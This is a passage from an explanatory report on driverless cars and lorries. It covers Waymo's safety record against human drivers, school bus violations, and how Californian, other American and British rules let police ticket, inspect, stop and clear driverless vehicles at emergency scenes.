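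The reduction is smallest for rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, nearly half of its total, against 169 expected from human drivers. It had 15 injury collisions at intersections, against 404 expected. In the rear-end collisions, usually another driver hit the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues examined two-vehicle rear-end crashes and found that other drivers hit Waymo cars 13 times and Waymo cars hit other vehicles twice. Harsh braking can provoke such crashes, so counting them regardless of fault seems right.

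Some limits of comparing Waymo with human drivers are harder to correct. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Waymo combines years of driving under different software versions, and the current version may be better or worse than their average. The comparison includes little or no snow and excludes freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo is safe on the freeways California barred it from in November.

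### Other companies

Outsiders can't calculate similar rates for the other companies, which must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless crashes worth reporting to the police for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 64 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage these counts don't show which was safer. California's April 2026 rules require all companies with permits to report their total miles, according to the California State Assembly paper, so researchers may eventually be able to compare them there.

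Because mileage data are missing, Jang's study compares the kinds of crash that occur rather than how often they occur. It used a language model to sort company crash reports into the categories in police data, and compared 828 of them with human drivers' crashes from the same years. Turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two are equal. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, but with so few cases it could plausibly be as high as 0.45. A careless fleet could have the same mix of crashes as a careful one but more of every kind.

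### Why deaths are harder to measure

Deaths per mile are so rare that a fleet can drive a very long way without one and still provide little evidence that it is safe. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in N miles is e^(−rN), where e is about 2.718. That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. So if a fleet has driven N miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/N, because a higher rate would have produced at least one death more than 95% of the time.

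The American road death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). It was about 1.2 in 2024. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.2, or about 273 million to show that it is below 1.1. Aurora's driverless lorries had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance would only rule out rates above about 680 per 100 million miles, more than 500 times the 2024 national rate.

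Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than the national rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, human drivers would average about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, with roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

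Waymo has driven about as far as the 3/N rule requires, but the rule applies only if there have been no deaths. The Assembly paper lists two deaths in the reports of all driverless companies since 2021, though the reports don't establish who caused the crashes. With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3. If both crashes involved Waymo cars, the upper bound over 271 million miles would be 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate in the IIHS comparison. Waymo says it has too few miles to analyse deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. Its rates imply about 3 such crashes, against 58 expected. That is strong evidence, provided that driverless cars' serious crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

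### School buses and the trouble with averages

A fleet can be very safe on average and still handle one situation badly. NHTSA's first school bus investigation of Waymo began after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that stopped beside a bus, then drove round the front of it, near pupils getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

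In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman gave a back-of-the-envelope estimate that Waymo's record of school bus violations was "perhaps 10x worse" than people's. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* gives the arithmetic. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, had recorded 24 violations by Waymo's roughly 200 cars there, or 12 for every 100 cars. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations altogether in an area with about 700,000 residents, so Koopman put the human figure at about 1%.

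School Transportation News' *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* reports a far higher ratio from another count, with one in four Waymo vehicles illegally passing a stopped school bus, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles. It concludes that Waymo was 65 times worse.

Both estimates are per vehicle, which is unfair to Waymo because a taxi drives much further than a private car. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 were about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car each week. A typical private car in the United States covers a little over 200. Adjusting for mileage divides the ratios by about five, to roughly 2 and 13. It would be best to compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but neither estimate includes the number of encounters. Waymo was probably worse than people at handling stopped buses, though tenfold looks too high as a rate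 per mile.

Waymo replied to an Austin television station that its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than human benchmarks. It reported "material improvement" since its software update and said it was "invested in demonstrating exceptional driving performance" around school buses. Koopman pointed out that being invested in demonstrating such performance doesn't mean having achieved it. The pedestrian figure doesn't resolve the complaint about school buses either, because it covers all of Waymo's driving, and only a tiny part of that is around school buses.

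Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States according to Education Week (2026). But tickets seem to deter them, since Austin's police found that about 98% of drivers who received one violation did not receive a second. Waymo's first software fixes did not stop its cars' violations, and every car had the same fault.

By Waymo's own account, its record has since improved, with no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But citations depend on a camera or a witness, and schools were closed for part of that time. NHTSA's new query, which covers 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*), should give better evidence of whether the record has improved.

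Koopman argues that a robotaxi should match a careful and competent driver in each specific situation, and that a good average can't excuse failure in a clear-cut one. The opposing argument is that Waymo's cars have had 87 fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and that keeping the cars off the road would put more people behind the wheel. That argument is strong only against removing the fleet entirely. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stop only during bus hours, and Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times. Waymo could have kept nearly all of the benefit while it fixed the fault.

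### Britain's statement of safety principles

On 17 June 2026, Britain's Department for Transport published a draft statement of safety principles in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The transport secretary must have particular regard to the final version when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under the ten principles, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
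2. stay under control at all times
3. predict hazards and respond to them early
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
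10. suit the territory where it will operate.

The sixth principle directly addresses the school bus problem. A fleet that injured fewer people overall but put schoolchildren at greater risk could fail to meet that principle.

The department proposes to hold machines to the same safety standard as careful and competent human drivers. In 2022 the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents agreed that machines should be safer than people in general but disagreed on which option to adopt. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one. The department argues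 that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would delay the safety benefits and go beyond a planned United Nations regulation based on the same careful driver.

The draft also sets no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets will be too small for some years to give statistically meaningful results, and crash figures become available only after a vehicle has been allowed onto the road. The department would instead judge behaviour, much as a driving examiner does, and expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to have fewer crashes. That is plausible for everyday driving, but an examiner could easily miss a rare fault, so much will depend on the yearly review of how the vehicles perform in use.

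Much of the evidence in the consultation paper comes from Waymo, whose headline figures compare its cars with all drivers in five American areas. Under the tenth principle, however, comparisons with human drivers should reflect British conditions and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. A company applying in Britain would therefore need a different benchmark, but Waymo says nobody has mileage figures for careful drivers alone.

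The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

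## How police enforce traffic rules against driverless cars and lorries

Approval standards and crash rates apply to whole fleets, but a traffic officer deals with one car that has just run one red light.

### A ticket needs a driver

Early on 27 September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn. They stopped it, found the driver's seat empty and reported the fault to Waymo. In a post quoted by Newsday (2025), the police said they didn't write a ticket because their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'".

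San Francisco's police had taken the same position two years earlier. In a 2023 internal memo, Chief William Scott told officers that they could not cite a car in driverless mode for a moving violation. According to ArcaMax, this was because officials interpreted state law to mean that only an actual driver could receive a traffic ticket.

That interpretation was open to argument. California's Vehicle Code already defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle with an empty driver's seat as the person who causes its technology to engage. "Person" in the code includes a corporation, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), so Waymo was arguably the operator. But traffic tickets were designed for human drivers. A Californian ticket is normally a notice to appear in court, and the officer lets the driver go once they have signed a promise to appear.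 A car can't sign, and a remote agent in Michigan or the Philippines has no obvious authority to sign for it.

The speed cameras that San Francisco introduced in 2025 can be used to ticket driverless cars because the tickets, like parking tickets, go to the registered owner. California's red-light cameras have traditionally had to photograph the driver's face as well as the number plate, so they cannot be used to ticket a car with no driver.

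### California's notice of noncompliance

In 2024 California passed AB 1777, which created the notice of noncompliance. Its author, Philip Ting, then a member of the State Assembly, said it would treat driverless cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025). Officers could begin issuing notices on 1 July 2026, although the California State Assembly paper gives the date as 1 January in one place.

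The regulation that the California DMV (the state's Department of Motor Vehicles) adopted in April 2026 sets out the procedure:

1. An officer sees a driverless car apparently break the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance.
2. If the officer stops the car, they state their name and department, and the reason for the stop, just as they would to a human driver. They may also tell the car's remote staff that a notice is coming.
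3. The officer fills in a form with the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the car's number plate. The form must also confirm that the automated driving system was engaged.
4. The officer leaves the form with the car's registration and insurance papers. The company has to tell the emergency services in advance where those are. If an employee has come to the scene, the officer can hand over the form instead.
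5. The company sends the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer has asked for a priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

An officer who doesn't stop the car has 72 hours to send the notice to both the company and the DMV.

Working out whether a person or the software was driving (step 3) is easy when the car is empty, but harder when somebody is in the driver's seat. The new rules therefore require a visible sign that the system is engaged, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

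The DMV can then demand far more evidence than any human driver could provide. This includes the car's speed, steering and braking commands, distance from nearby objects, and camera footage marked with whatever the software was tracking. The DMV can also ask for audio and video of the stop itself, which would show the officer's conduct too. Under a separate power, it can request the software version and details of every similar incident. This may be the most useful demand, because cars running the same software have the same faults.

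Under the statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), the manufacturer may contest the notice by disputing what happened or whether it happened. The notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe.

One practical weakness is when the deadlines start. The statute set a default of 72 hours from when the officer issued the notice but let the DMV choose a different period, and the DMV chose to count from receipt. After a stop, the notice may be in the glovebox of an empty car that returns immediately to service. It isn't clear whether the company has received it at that point or only when someone opens the glovebox. The officer may alert the remote staff but doesn't have to. In November, a Waymo taxi crossed San Francisco with a parking ticket on its windscreen, which suggests that paper left on a driverless car can go unnoticed for a while.

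No count of the notices issued since July appears to be public, so it is unclear how often police use the scheme. Maxwell, writing more than four months after it began, described how it works but gave no number.

### A ticket without a fine

The notices are closer to official complaints than to tickets, though news reports often called them tickets, as in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. According to the California State Assembly paper, a notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do after receiving one. A driver who gets enough tickets can lose their licence, but a company faces no comparable automatic consequence, however many notices it receives.

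The paper also objects that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and have no clear way to check that the company did. This is only partly right, since the adopted rule does require a copy when the officer hasn't stopped the car. After a traffic stop, however, the DMV depends on the company to report itself. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns manufacturers that a late or missing notice may lead to the restriction, suspension or loss of a permit. But the DMV would first have to learn of the officer's notice, and the simplest remedy would be to have officers send it a copy every time.

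Defenders of the system can reply that a company fears losing its permit far more than a fine. A few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo, while losing access to a city or to the freeways would cost it a great deal. According to the DMV's explanation in the Miami Herald, the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behaviour, so the department reviews each incident and decides what the manufacturer must fix.

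### What parking tickets show about fines

San Francisco has been fining Waymo for years, though only for parking. Its records offer a rough test of how the company responds to fines. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports, using data obtained from the city, that Waymo received 8,309 tickets and $957,008 in fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026, or about $115 a ticket.

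The fines don't seem to have had much effect. In 2024 Waymo had about 300 cars in San Francisco and received 589 tickets, about two per car, according to heise online's *Waymo*. By mid-2026 it had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, and at that year's pace they would receive about 7,500 tickets in twelve months, or six per car, roughly triple the 2024 rate. Some of the increase may come from each car making more stops or from keener traffic wardens. But some of the 1,200 cars work outside San Francisco, which makes the recent rate look lower than it is.

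Waymo's parking fines total close to a million dollars, but in the first half of 2026 they cost only about $2 per car per day. A company might reasonably treat that as the price of stopping where passengers want to get in, and human drivers often make the same calculation. Waymo received a tiny share of the 1.2 million parking tickets San Francisco issued in 2024.

Maxwell reports that 577 of the tickets were for one stretch of road near Pier 39, a tourist attraction, and 2,038 were for taking spaces meant for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking tickets were for stopping in tow-away zones, according to The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*. A courier who got a few tickets at the same address would probably start parking elsewhere, and Waymo could in principle keep its whole fleet away from the kerb near Pier 39 with one change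 to its map. Waymo says it is working to improve its parking, and the Pier 39 tickets may have stopped at some point. Still, hundreds of tickets at one address suggest that $115 a ticket is too little to make Waymo treat an easy fix as urgent.

The defenders are probably right that small fines would do little, but that doesn't mean the threat to a permit works for ordinary violations. The DMV used its permit powers in November to bar Waymo from freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026), but that followed repeated incursions into construction zones, which can kill people. Before this year's rules the department had acted against only two companies, and it's hard to imagine it restricting a fleet over a few dozen illegal U-turns. Minor offences therefore carry no fine, and restricting a permit is too severe a penalty to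 use for them. A set charge that rose each time the same fault recurred would suit a fleet better, because leaving a known fault unrepaired would become steadily more expensive.

*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will penalise companies whose vehicles obstruct first responders for more than 30 minutes. The same limit appeared in SB 1246, a bill before the legislature in the summer. The version the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance analysed in July would have let city attorneys and county counsel sue for up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation. They could also have sued a company for breaking the terms of its state permit, which would have given cities a remedy that didn't depend on the DMV.

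### Ticketing the company as if it were the driver

Other American states took a shorter route and decided who counts as the driver. Their laws differ on who that is.

Arizona holds companies responsible for traffic violations by their driverless cars. In 2018, a governor's order allowed police to cite whoever was testing or operating a driverless car, and in 2021 the legislature passed a similar rule into law. Before running cars without a driver, a company must acknowledge in writing that a traffic violation can lead to a citation.

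A 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when assessing compliance with traffic laws, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. This is simple for Waymo, which owns both its cars and their software, but it matters more for lorries. If a haulage company buys its own lorries and subscribes to Aurora's driving system, Aurora presumably still owns the system, so a speeding ticket would go to Aurora rather than the haulage company.

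Also in 2017, Georgia extended its definition of an operator to include a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with its driving system engaged. That most naturally means the operating company, but the literal wording could also cover a passenger who taps a button to start the ride. It would be absurd to ticket the passenger for how the car then drives.

These laws give police a way to act on a driverless car's traffic violation, which San Bruno's officers lacked, but officers still have to know how to use it. In June 2024, police in Phoenix, Arizona, stopped a Waymo car that had been driving on the wrong side of the road. Arizona had allowed citations for driverless cars for years, yet the dispatch record reads "unable to issue citation to computer". California's notice should be easier to use because it comes with its own form and instructions on where to leave it.

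An ordinary ticket is also a much weaker deterrent to a company than to a human driver. Licence points and higher insurance premiums do much to deter human drivers, but Waymo has no driving licence to lose. The remaining penalty is a fine set for one person's budget, which has the same problem as San Francisco's parking tickets. Texas seems to have recognised this, because a 2025 law introduced a state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles that officials can suspend.

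Tickets from Austin's school bus cameras go to the vehicle's owner, so their effects on human drivers and Waymo can be compared directly. They worked far better on human drivers. Part of the reason may be that the fault in Waymo's vehicles was hard to fix, which a larger fine wouldn't have changed. But a person who can't learn to stop for school buses eventually loses the right to drive, while ticketing a company doesn't automatically lead to that consequence.

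### Britain's traffic infraction

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does something that would have been an offence had a person been in control. The infraction gives the regulator a reason to investigate the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act does not treat that company as the driver, and nobody is guilty of a crime as a result of the infraction.

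Some offences depend on what the driver knew or intended, which is a problem when the driver is imaginary. The Act therefore assumes that nothing could be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. A car can still commit an infraction by speeding or running a red light, since a person can commit either offence without meaning to. It can also commit one by driving carelessly, because courts compare the driving with what a careful and competent driver would have done. But wilfully obstructing a police officer requires intent, so a car that blocked an officer couldn't commit an infraction on that basis, though it might commit one by ignoring the officer's traffic signals.

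The assumption presumably works against companies too. A British driver who fails to stop after a crash has a defence if they can show that they didn't notice it. If nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's mind, a company can't use this defence, and a car that drove on because its sensors missed the impact would have committed the infraction.

After investigating, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make amends or change how its vehicles behave, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A user-in-charge, meaning a person on board who could take control, is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove itself. Britain's scheme has an advantage over California's because it includes a sanction short of restricting the fleet. It also avoids ticketing a company as though it were a motorist. But the scheme is untested, because Britain can't authorise vehicles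 under the Act until its statement of safety principles is final, which is unlikely before 2027. How well it works will depend on whether police report minor infractions that lead to no ticket and whether the regulator has enough staff to investigate them.

### Lorries at the roadside

Officers check much more about a lorry than how it is driven, and much of American haulage law assigns tasks to the driver. Before setting off, the driver must be satisfied that the brakes, steering, tyres, lights and trailer coupling are in working order. Within the first 50 miles, the driver must stop to check that the load is still secure, unless the trailer is sealed. Depot staff can do the first check at least as well as a driver, but a driverless lorry has nobody aboard to do the second or re-secure the load. This is one reason to start with sealed trailers running between depots.

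Federal rules require a driver to put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes of a breakdown. On a divided highway, the driver places them about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the lorry. A car at 65 mph covers 200 feet in about two seconds, so the furthest triangle gives an approaching driver about that much more warning than the lorry alone would, and more where a bend or the crest of a hill hides the lorry.

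Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing lorries, asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates American haulage, refused in December 2024 because the companies hadn't shown that beacons would be as safe. Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the agency gave it a temporary waiver. Beacons come on at once, and nobody has to walk along a freeway shoulder to place them. But they are fixed to the lorry, so they are least useful where it has stopped just out of sight of approaching drivers.

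Roadside inspections are harder to adapt. In the fullest type, an inspector questions the driver, checks the driver's licence and hours of work, and examines the vehicle while the driver works the lights and brakes. If the cab is empty, the inspector can't do the driver checks, which make up about half of the inspection, and has nobody in the cab to work the controls for the rest. American inspectors have a vehicle-only inspection for lorries without a driver present, but it still requires someone to apply the brakes, either a technician at the scene or remote staff who can work the controls on request.

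The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American inspectors, proposes to move most inspections of driverless lorries from the roadside to the depot. Under a standard it approved in 2022, employees of the haulage company take a 40-hour course and then inspect each lorry before it leaves, and again at intervals on a long trip. The lorry may not leave with any defect on the inspection list, whereas roadside inspectors take a lorry off the road only for serious faults. On the way, it signals electronically to officers that it has passed inspection and that its driving system is working. It can then pass weigh stations without stopping, and officers stop it only if they see an immediate danger or are investigating a crash.

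The company's own inspections probably catch more worn tyres and faulty lights than occasional roadside checks do, but the company loses money whenever its employees hold a lorry back. Surprise inspections are effective for human-driven fleets partly because the inspector doesn't work for the operator, so some random police checks at depots would be worth keeping.

According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), driverless lorries must still stop at the Highway Patrol's weigh stations. Officers there can check that a lorry carries its manufacturer's proof that the model is approved, and that it isn't hauling cargo the state bans from driverless lorries, such as hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. These inspections are some way off, because a developer must first complete 500,000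 miles with a test driver on board.

If an inspector finds a dangerous fault, the lorry has to stay where it is until someone repairs it. Under federal rules, the driver is also expected to deliver the inspection report to the haulage company, normally at the next terminal. A driverless lorry could carry the paper, but there would be no driver to tell the company it was there. Electronic reports sent straight to the company would solve this, and many inspectors already file them.

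California's DMV may also suspend a developer's permit immediately if federal regulators order the haulage business registered for the lorry out of service, whether for an unsatisfactory safety rating, an imminent hazard or unpaid penalties. That business may not be the developer. If Aurora's customers run their own lorries under its subscription, one customer's unpaid federal fines could put Aurora's Californian permit at risk. Aurora would therefore have good reason to check that its customers pay their fines as well as maintain their lorries.

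## Stopping a driverless vehicle and clearing an emergency scene

Police and firefighters often need a car to do something immediately, such as pull over or get out of an ambulance's way. A notice of noncompliance doesn't help with this because it records something the car has already done. A human driver can usually work out what they want from a siren, a wave or a shout. A driverless car's software may recognise the same signals, but if it doesn't, somebody has to reach the company's staff or move the car by hand.

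### A traffic stop from start to finish

Companies explain the procedure in a first responder interaction plan, a manual for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. California has required one since 2018. Texas now makes commercial operators file one with its Department of Public Safety, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). Waymo's *California Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2024) is a detailed example that covers the company's Jaguar cars but predates California's newest rules.

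A Waymo car's sensors detect emergency vehicles by their appearance, lights and sirens. If a police car behind it flashes its lights, the Waymo car should pull over once it finds a safe place, then stay there for the whole stop.

Hand signals are harder, because a wave can mean "stop" or "come on" depending on who makes it and which driver they are facing. Waymo says its cars can interpret first responders' signals, according to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*. *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the company's training for responders also covers how the cars react to an officer directing traffic. But in November, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

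Once the car has stopped, Waymo's staff can speak to the officer through it, lower the windows and unlock the doors. The officer can also ring a 24-hour hotline and give the number plate and location, or press a button on the steering wheel to request a call. Copies of the registration and insurance papers are in containers on both front sun visors.

Responders can't easily tell from outside whether an empty car is about to drive off. The simplest precaution is to open a door, because the car won't drive itself with a door open. It also won't drive itself in Park, with the parking brake on, or after an airbag has inflated. Waymo tells responders to keep a door open until they have switched the car off or cut a low-voltage power cable, and to chock the wheels, since a car can roll even when it isn't driving itself.

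Opening a door keeps the car still, but nobody can move it while it is in autonomous mode because the gear selector, parking brake and start-stop button don't respond. The officer has to ask Waymo to authorise manual mode, and may have to prove their identity first. If the gears then shift, the car is in manual mode. A tow truck should carry the car on a flatbed. In an emergency, if nobody at Waymo answers, responders may move it however they can, even if that damages the sensors.

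To end the stop, a Waymo employee asks the officer to confirm that the car may continue by itself.

Waymo's staff communicate with any passengers through the car's speakers and screens. According to its plan, May Mobility arranges another vehicle for a rider whose shuttle police have pulled over. The company planned a driverless shuttle service in Arlington, Texas, for 2026. In its *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), Zoox asks officers to assume that people on board are riders, not company contacts. An officer looking for a suspect who left a crime scene in a robotaxi would presumably have the company hold the car still before approaching anyone inside, reversing the usual order.

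### Sixteen companies, eighteen manuals

The details vary between companies. Tesla keeps the papers in the glovebox, and an officer has to contact its support staff to get them, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan*. To move a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat robotaxi, a responder must be in uniform and ask support staff for control, according to Tesla's rescue sheet. Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody could get in and drive one manually.

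Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies. Few patrol officers will have read them all, and an officer beside a stalled car needs the right one immediately. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* web page reports that the company has trained more than 35,000 responders from over 150 agencies in person. That training is substantial, but it covers only one company's vehicles. Regulators could probably achieve more by requiring every company to keep the papers in the same place and use the same method of switching to manual control.

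### Blocked streets and fire scenes

San Francisco's emergency services complained about driverless cars well before the state wrote its current rules. In January 2023 the county transportation authority asked the Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service citywide. According to the California State Assembly paper, the authority's letter described emergency calls about cars that had stopped in traffic lanes, some for minutes and others for hours. The true number of stops was probably higher, because most of the reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice.

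Early that year, firefighters smashed the front window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it driving over their hoses. By August, the fire department had logged 55 cases of interference since January. It also reported that two Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian who had been hit by a bus and later died in hospital. Cruise disputed this, saying one car had moved off promptly and the ambulance had room to pass. After further incidents that month, including a collision with a fire engine, Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet.

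The 2026 Austin case is easier to assess because there is video of it. On 1 March, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance heading for a bar where a gunman had killed three people, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* notes in a link to the footage. An officer had to move the car. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, but it is unclear how much time the ambulance crew lost.

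On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In the letter, Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". The term "functional insufficiency" matters legally because a regulator that regards a failure as a defect in the vehicle can press for a recall.

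The following week, Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke and could get in the way of emergency crews, according to Al Jazeera's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls self-driving vehicles amid emergency response issues*. FOX Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation* reports that a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene in Las Vegas some months before the company's chief executive said "We need to be regulated".

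### California's emergency line

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless vehicles in California have had to maintain a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever a vehicle is on a public road. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that lets an officer beside it reach an operator within the same time. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

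If a car has an override that lets someone at the scene move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override and train them to use it. The DMV can't renew a company's permit or approve an expansion of its operational design domain unless the company certifies that it complies with all these rules. Heavy lorries are exempt from the voice, override and certification rules, but not from the telephone line rule. The exemption is odd, because a stalled lorry blocks more of the road than a car and is harder to push aside.

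California passed the 30-second limit in 2024, but it wasn't yet in force during the San Francisco blackout, when a dispatcher waited 53 minutes on hold. The limit applies only to the wait for an answer, so the car can stay in the way for longer. In Austin, an officer using the line could have waited 30 seconds, then had to identify the car and perhaps prove their identity before Waymo released the controls. That might still have been quicker than what happened, but on a clear street the call could have taken most of the three minutes.

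The statute also requires the operator to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". No one can follow more than a thousand cars at once, so this presumably means a screen on which the operator can quickly find any of them. Staffing matters more than the screen. San Francisco's dispatchers made only 31 calls during the blackout, which a few people could have handled if staff hadn't also had to answer requests from the cars.

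### Geofencing directives

California also lets officials send a geofencing directive to clear a district, because phoning about one car at a time is slow. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can issue one, and the statute's list of eligible officials is open-ended. They can use any common means of communication and identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates. A directive requires an emergency, defined as something sudden and unexpected that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential services. The official sets an initial duration and may extend it.

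Within two minutes of receiving the directive, the company must order its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This limit doesn't cover the time the vehicles then take to clear the streets. A car at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one that was well outside the area could reach the fire before the company had to send the order.

The DMV first proposed a stricter rule, which barred driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that had sent the message allowed travel to resume (California DMV, 2025). Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the department narrowed the rule to a duty to "issue direction" to the fleet (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*).

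Yet when the California DMV announced the final rules, it still described the stricter outcome, in which cars inside the zone must leave and no others may enter. It said it may restrict or suspend a permit for violations, depending on the circumstances. The statute sets no fine. A company that sent the order on time but whose cars stayed put could argue that it had complied. The DMV could reply that a fleet which doesn't respond to its own company's orders is an unreasonable risk, and restrict the permit for that reason.

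Ordering a vehicle to leave can also be a mistake, because a car parked beside a burning building may do less harm by staying than by trying to get out past hoses and ladders. For lorries, the route out may not be legal. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, remote staff must follow first responders' directions when a closure forces a detour. If the detour is too low, narrow or weak for the lorry, the company must make sure it parks legally while someone checks whether it can safely go that way.

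### Britain's stopping and seizure powers

British police can already require a person driving a vehicle to stop, but an empty vehicle has no driver to instruct. Section 57 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) lets an officer direct the vehicle through its own equipment. Depending on the design, the officer could presumably give a hand signal to its cameras or a spoken instruction over a voice link. The officer's authority then doesn't depend on someone in a call centre answering, as it largely does in California.

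A vehicle can be seized and detained under section 58 only if ministers have made regulations, and it is unclear whether they have. If they haven't, the effect is limited, because the main authorisation scheme hasn't started and police can remove an obstructing vehicle under ordinary traffic law. The lack of regulations would matter if police wanted to hold a vehicle because of how it had driven.

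Ministers can also license operators for journeys with nobody on board able to take over. These operators would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, so Britain could adopt California's 30-second limit or choose another.

London may settle some of this sooner. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) reported evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". No driverless passenger service had yet begun in the city, so that evidence presumably concerned test vehicles or experience abroad. The committee wants Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, to insist on clear plans for dealing with emergency services before it consents to a service. TfL has leverage because the government can't issue a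 permit for London without its consent. But TfL can use that leverage only once on each application, and a plan that looks good on paper may still fail on a night like San Francisco's.

### Should police command vehicles directly?

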